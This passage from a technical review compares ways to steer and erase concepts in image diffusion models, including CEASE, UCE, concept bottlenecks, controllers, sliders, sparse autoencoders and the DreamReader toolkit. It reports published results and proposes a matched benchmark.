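Preserving other concepts is harder when erasure requests arrive one after another. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* for methods like UCE. Each edit adds a matrix α·βᵀ to the weights, which shifts the output for a text vector c by (β·c) · α. So β determines how strongly the edit responds to a word, and α determines the direction of the shift. The total shift after N edits is the sum of the individual shifts. If 100 edits each shift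 the output for an unrelated word by one unit, the total is 100 units when the shifts are all in the same direction, but √100 = 10 units when they are all at right angles to each other.

The CEASE method requires β·c\* = 0 for the replacement that all the edits share, such as "a person", so that later edits can't alter it. When earlier edits interfere with a new one, CEASE also removes the main directions of those earlier edits from α.

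The researchers used it to erase 100 celebrities one by one from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Afterwards, a classifier recognised the erased celebrities in 3.5% of pictures, down from 88.0%. It recognised 100 other celebrities, who were meant to be kept, in 65.9% of pictures, down from 70.6%. The next best method, SPEED, scored 54.4% on the kept celebrities, and UCE scored 0%. Gandikota and colleagues had erased 100 artists with UCE in a single calculation and found little harm to ordinary pictures, so much of the damage here probably comes from repeating the edit.

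CEASE kept over 90% of the original accuracy on people with similar faces, which might seem to be a hard case for preservation. The evidence that it preserves pictures for ordinary captions is weaker. The edited model still followed its prompts, with a CLIP score of 26.24 against the original 26.52. But its pictures had changed considerably, with an FID of 46.2 from the unedited model's pictures, hardly better than the closest competitor's 47.5.

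## Bottlenecks compared with the other methods

Concept erasure affects every picture a model will make, so it suits a request like "never paint in this artist's style". Most of the other methods change one picture at a time, as in "make this face smile".

### Make this face smile

A concept bottleneck takes a lot of preparation, because someone has to list each concept, such as "smiling", before training and supply labels or a classifier for it. To edit a picture, the user then changes one variable. They can also read the predicted probability of every other concept on the list, such as lipstick. Kulkarni and colleagues insert an autoencoder into a trained generator, and users can pass the edited activation through its encoder again to see whether those predictions have shifted.

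An attribute direction needs labelled faces or pairs of prompts, and the edit adds a vector to the activation. The user can compare this vector with the ones for age or gender, but its individual numbers have no names. A slider needs opposed prompts and a training run. It changes the weights, and the only named quantity the user can inspect is the slider's strength. Guidance towards "smiling" needs only a second description, and the user can see where in the image it altered the noise prediction. Prompt-to-Prompt needs an edited prompt and shows an attention map for each word.

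Training a sparse autoencoder requires a large store of activations, but users don't have to specify a concept, such as a smile, until they search the dictionary of learned features for it. Before using a feature, they can look at the image patches that activate it most. Concept erasure doesn't suit this request because it would alter every face the model generates.

### Never paint in this artist's style

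A request that a generator never imitate an artist's style applies to every prompt and every user. A setting that affects one picture at a time can meet this request only if an operator runs the generator and applies the setting every time. With a bottleneck, the operator would fix the artist's variable at zero. The artist must already be on the bottleneck's list of concepts, which takes the same preparation as the concept "smiling". Directions, sliders and sparse features can also suppress a style if the operator applies them every time.

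Erasing a concept from the weights can take much less preparation than building a bottleneck. UCE needs only two phrases, such as "Van Gogh style" and "art" in an example from *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024). Pham and colleagues contrast attention-based methods like UCE with output-based ones, which retrain the model's noise prediction and typically take thousands of updates. Neither type leaves a named variable that the user can read afterwards, so the only way to check the erasure is to generate pictures and look for the style.

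Some erasure methods do not change the original weights. *Receler* (2023) trains a small added module that removes the concept from the output of each cross-attention layer. Anyone who has the complete model could run it without the module.

The table compares the families of methods. The last column names the largest image generators in the studies discussed so far.

| Family | Who supplies the names | Must the picture pass through the named variable? | Is the generator retrained? | Does the change last when others hold the weights? | Largest generators tested |
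|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck trained with the generator | Developer, beforehand | Partly, because the unknown channel and U-Net shortcuts go around it | Yes | No, anyone can reset the variable | Small face and bird generators |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | Developer, beforehand | Partly, and in diffusion models only in the later steps | No | No | 256-pixel diffusion model, 512-pixel GAN |
| Concept controller | Developer, beforehand | No | No | No | Same as above |
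| Attribute direction | Researcher, before or after the search | No | No | No | FLUX.1-dev |
| Slider | User beforehand, or a language model afterwards | No | No, only an adapter | No, users can remove the adapter | SDXL |
| Guidance | User, in a description or through a scorer | No | No | No | FLUX.1-dev |
| Attention maps and attention steering | User, in words or prompts | No | No | No | FLUX for maps, SDXL for steering |
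| Sparse autoencoder | Person or language model, usually afterwards | No | No | Only if a further step writes the edit into the weights | SDXL-Turbo, SANA |
| Erasure in the weights | Whoever orders the erasure | There is no such variable | Yes, in part | Yes, but attacks can recover the concept | FLUX.1-dev |

Of these methods, only bottlenecks make the image depend on named variables. Researchers have measured how well bottlenecks steer images only on generators much smaller than those used to test most of the other methods.

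### Steering without a bottleneck

Kulkarni and colleagues trained the concept controller and the bottleneck on the same frozen generators, so comparing them is a good test of whether steering requires a bottleneck. The controller had higher steerability in all nine combinations of generator and dataset.

Some of that advantage comes from the controller's search for a suitable change to each picture. When the bottleneck's encoder used the same search, the controller still did better in seven of the nine combinations.

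Human raters saw less difference between the two. They saw a smile in 77.3% of one GAN's faces edited through the bottleneck and in 77.4% of those edited with the controller. When the aim was to make a face female, the figures were 17.7% and 19.9%. The bottleneck's encoder with the search reached 41.5%, higher than both.

The results are different for molecules. Balaji, Kumar and Varshney (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks*, compared a bottleneck, a controller and an ordinary conditional generator on organic molecules with up to nine heavy atoms. Their concepts are structural features, such as a four-membered ring. A fixed rule determines whether each one is present, so classifier errors can't affect the scores.

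In each cell of the next table, the first number is the percentage of attempts that produced the requested change, and the second is the percentage of other concepts that stayed the same.

| Concepts and change | Conditional generator | Bottleneck | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 balanced, on | 16.1 / 78.2 | 32.0 / 54.8 | 18.8 / 66.7 |
| 10 balanced, off | 30.3 / 75.6 | 47.5 / 51.7 | 39.8 / 64.1 |
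| 10 uncorrelated, on | 25.1 / 75.3 | 32.5 / 62.9 | 20.0 / 67.7 |
| 10 uncorrelated, off | 43.8 / 71.5 | 56.7 / 57.5 | 45.2 / 62.8 |
| 35 balanced, on | 15.4 / 79.2 | 17.8 / 71.4 | 19.0 / 67.8 |
| 35 balanced, off | 27.4 / 78.0 | 27.3 / 71.2 | 35.5 / 65.2 |
| 35 uncorrelated, on | 15.1 / 79.0 | 13.5 / 72.7 | 13.3 / 70.7 |
| 35 uncorrelated, off | 44.6 / 78.3 | 32.0 / 78.2 | 41.8 / 69.1 |

The bottleneck made the requested change more often than the controller in five of the table's eight rows. But in seven rows, the method that succeeded more often also changed more of the other concepts, so it may simply have made stronger edits. Balaji and colleagues note the same trade-off when they vary the maximum size of the controller's edits. The table can't show which method steers better because it doesn't compare them at equal levels of off-target change.

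Another experiment tested whether interventions fail because they use concept combinations that don't occur in the training data. Suppose a molecule has the concept pattern (0, 0, 1) and the user wants to turn on the first concept. The usual intervention sets the pattern to (1, 0, 1). If no training molecule has that pattern but some have (1, 0, 0), the alternative is to use (1, 0, 0), the nearest real pattern that includes the requested concept.

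With 35 balanced concepts, this raised the bottleneck's success rate at turning concepts on from 17.8% to 31.5%. With 10 balanced concepts, the rate rose from 32.0% to 35.9%. Unrealistic combinations therefore seem to explain many of the failures with long lists but few of those with short lists. The controller did worse with these targets, succeeding in only 5% to 9% of attempts to turn a concept on.

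Control doesn't require a bottleneck. In most tests, the controller steered images at least as well as the bottleneck, and with 35 uncorrelated concepts, even the conditional molecule generator was better than the bottleneck at changing a single concept. The stronger reason to build a bottleneck is that it makes the output depend on variables that people can read.

### Sparse features with labels

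A sparse autoencoder whose features have been matched to labels resembles a post-hoc bottleneck. It splits an activation into three parts:

h = n + u + r

An activation can be split into the contribution of named features, the contribution of unnamed features, and a reconstruction error. A post-hoc bottleneck also has named scores and unlabelled numbers, but the generator continues from the output of the bottleneck's decoder, so it loses anything the decoder fails to rebuild. *CASL* instead adds its edit to the original activation, which keeps the unnamed features' contribution and the reconstruction error.

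Suppose h is (2, 1, 0.5). The smile feature contributes (2, 0, 0), the unnamed features contribute (0, 1, 0), and the error is (0, 0, 0.5). Setting the smile feature to zero and decoding the rest gives (0, 1, 0). Subtracting only the smile feature's contribution from h gives (0, 1, 0.5). If the third coordinate also helps the model draw a smile, the second edit leaves that part in place.

The error can matter even when reconstruction looks nearly perfect. At the dictionary size used in *CASL*, the cosine between original and rebuilt activations was 0.993, which still leaves an error of at least √(1 − 0.993²), or about 12%, of the activation's length. *CASL* doesn't report how much information about smiles this error contains.

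*Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder as a bottleneck for image classification. It trains the autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors and has a vision-language model name each feature from the images that activate it most. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) use labels during training to tie each concept in a diffusion model to a single feature. They report a 9.22% improvement in erasing objects over the best earlier sparse-autoencoder method, with 96.67% less searching for suitable settings.

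The closest direct comparison between bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders comes from Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. The first author also led the work on the concept controller. Their method, CB-SAE, combines the two designs:

1. A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features learns from the activations of CLIP's image encoder.
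2. Automatic tests score each feature for interpretability, meaning how well a concept name fits it, and for steerability, meaning how well the output matches that name when the feature is active.
3. The researchers delete the features with the lowest combined scores.
4. They add a small bottleneck for concepts that the user wants but the remaining features don't cover, and train it while the remaining features stay fixed.

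Only 18.8% of the original features scored above average on both tests, and about 17% would be expected to if the two scores were unrelated. A clear name is therefore a poor guide to whether a feature can steer the output. The dictionary covered only 28% of a list of 20,000 common English words, but 96% of a smaller set of visual concepts.

CB-SAE was 32.1% more interpretable and 14.5% more steerable than the plain sparse autoencoder, averaged over vision-language models and UnCLIP, which generates images from CLIP vectors. This supports adding named concepts to a sparse autoencoder, but it doesn't show how a bottleneck alone compares with a sparse autoencoder alone. The edits are also made in CLIP rather than in the denoiser.

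### Setting a concept to zero

Fixing a bottleneck variable at zero looks like an easy way to erase a concept. It works only if the rest of the model can't supply the concept without that variable. Suppose the later layers draw an artist's style whenever

2 · c + 1.5 · u > 1

where c is the artist's variable and u is a number in the unknown channel. With c = 1 and u = 1, the sum is 3.5. With c = 0, it is still 1.5, and the style remains. Setting c to zero removes the style only when u is at most 2/3.

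Besides the unknown channel, the style could pass through the U-Net's skip connections or form in the early denoising steps, before a post-hoc bottleneck is active. In a text-to-image model, the prompt could also reintroduce the style through cross-attention layers after the bottleneck. Other named concepts could contribute too, if the list included "thick brushstrokes" or "Post-Impressionism".

The molecule experiments give a rough idea of how often switching a concept off fails. When asked to remove a single feature, the bottleneck succeeded in only 27% to 57% of attempts. Balaji and colleagues suspect that bottleneck leakage causes the failures, but didn't test for it. Some of the failures are simply invalid molecules, which they always count as failures, and 26% to 31% of the bottleneck generators' molecules were invalid even without an intervention.

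The variable also has to stay at zero, but anyone with the weights can set it back to one unless the developer deletes the part of the layer that produces the vector for "present". Even then, the later layers may be able to draw the style if they receive the right activation. In Lu and colleagues' terms, this would be avoidance rather than removal.

### Scores that count different events

Published scores can't show which method is best because they measure different things. Steerability counts pictures that gain a concept they lacked. The Editing Precision Ratio compares the change in one attribute with the average change in others. Erasure accuracy counts pictures that lack a concept requested in the prompt.

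Steerability and the precision ratio, the first two measures, can rank the same methods in opposite order. Suppose method A makes 40 of 50 serious faces smile, and shifts both the smile score and the other scores by 4 points on average. Method B makes 20 of the 50 smile, and shifts the smile score by 2 points and the other scores by 0.5 on average. Method A has higher steerability (80% against 40%), but method B has a higher precision ratio (4 against 1).

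The measures also have different baselines. An intervention that does nothing has a steerability of zero. But when *CASL* passed photographs through the model without editing them, the precision ratio for smiling was 0.68, because small reconstruction errors also count as changes. Erasure scores can also be high before anything is erased, as Kumar and colleagues' scores for removing styles from FLUX were.

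The word "steerability" has several meanings. In their work on post-hoc bottlenecks, Kulkarni and colleagues measured it by running a classifier on the finished images. For CB-SAE, they showed a vision-language model a blank white image, activated one feature and compared the model's one-word description with the feature's name. This tests whether a feature can bring up a concept, but it can't show whether steering also changes a face's identity or hair, because the blank image contains no face.

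A brief search in October 2026 found no study that compared a concept bottleneck with sliders or concept erasure on the same image generator. Most research on interpreting diffusion models is also divided by topic. Of the 81 studies that Lakhani and colleagues reviewed, 35 examined internal representations, 16 traced outputs to training data and 14 examined the denoising process.

### DreamReader

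Prakash and colleagues released DreamReader in March 2026 to make such methods easier to use together. It is an open-source toolkit with four kinds of experiment:

- *Localisation* scales, corrupts or switches off parts of the model and ranks them by their effect.
- *Steering* finds directions or trains small edits, then applies them at chosen places, steps and strengths.
- *Stitching* learns to translate activations from one model or module into those of another.
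- *Sparse autoencoders* are available for both training and editing.

A settings file specifies the model, prompts, random seeds and intervention, so another researcher can repeat the experiment. All four kinds of tools report the same basic outputs, including CLIP scores, LPIPS and running time. The steering tools can also plot success against the intervention's strength or location.

DreamReader provides much of the software for a fair comparison, but that comparison hasn't been done yet, and the experiments published with the toolkit don't rank the methods. The toolkit doesn't include concept bottlenecks or weight-editing erasure, and support for FLUX-style models is still planned. Its common measures are also insufficient. For example, LPIPS rises when an edit adds glasses as requested, but also when it makes an unwanted change to the hair.

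### A matched test

A matched test would apply every method to one generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a practical choice because researchers have already used directions, sparse autoencoders and sliders on it or close relatives, and erasure research has mostly used version 1.4. Researchers could add a post-hoc bottleneck without retraining the generator, though nobody has yet shown that one works well in a model of this size. If the results were clear, they could repeat the test on FLUX.

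The test should give every method the same concept names, the same number of labels and the same amount of computation. The concepts could be ten facial attributes and ten artists, including correlated attributes, such as lipstick and make-up, and artists with similar styles. Comparing the more elaborate methods with a controller, a plain direction and an edited prompt would show whether the added complexity is worthwhile. The test should also include an edit that does nothing and an image generated from new noise as baselines.

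For "make this face smile", every method would start from the same prompts and noise. The researchers would then vary the strength m and record two quantities:

S(m) = share of faces without a smile that gain one

O(m) = share of other listed attributes that change

They would compare S at the same value of O, for example when 5% of the other attributes change. If a controller makes 60% of faces smile at that point and a bottleneck 50%, the controller steers better, even if the bottleneck has a higher maximum score. An edit should also leave the background alone, which the attribute list doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues measured background changes by fixing an outline around the object and computing LPIPS outside it. On SANA-Sprint, editing the prompt changed the requested attribute about as much as their dense direction did, but changed the surroundings 2.7 times as much.

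The strength should be chosen on separate pictures, not adjusted to give each test picture its best score. The classifiers should be different from any that helped train the methods, and people should check a sample of the classifiers' decisions. A success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 pictures, but about 17 points with the 32 pictures per attribute that *CASL* used.

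The test prompts for "never paint in this artist's style" should include the artist's name, descriptions of the style without the name, and the names of similar artists whose styles the model should still be able to produce. The tests should also include having the edited model finish pictures that the original model began. Each method would be tested once with an operator who always applies the edit and once with an attacker who has the weights and can remove modules, reset variables or retrain the model for a fixed number of steps.

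Two more experiments would show where the remaining information is. Researchers could set the artist's variable to zero, then replace the unknown channel with its average over pictures by other artists. If the style disappears only after the replacement, the unknown channel was supplying it. They could also run the labelled sparse autoencoder with and without its reconstruction error. If removing the error makes its edits more effective, some of the concept was in the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct.
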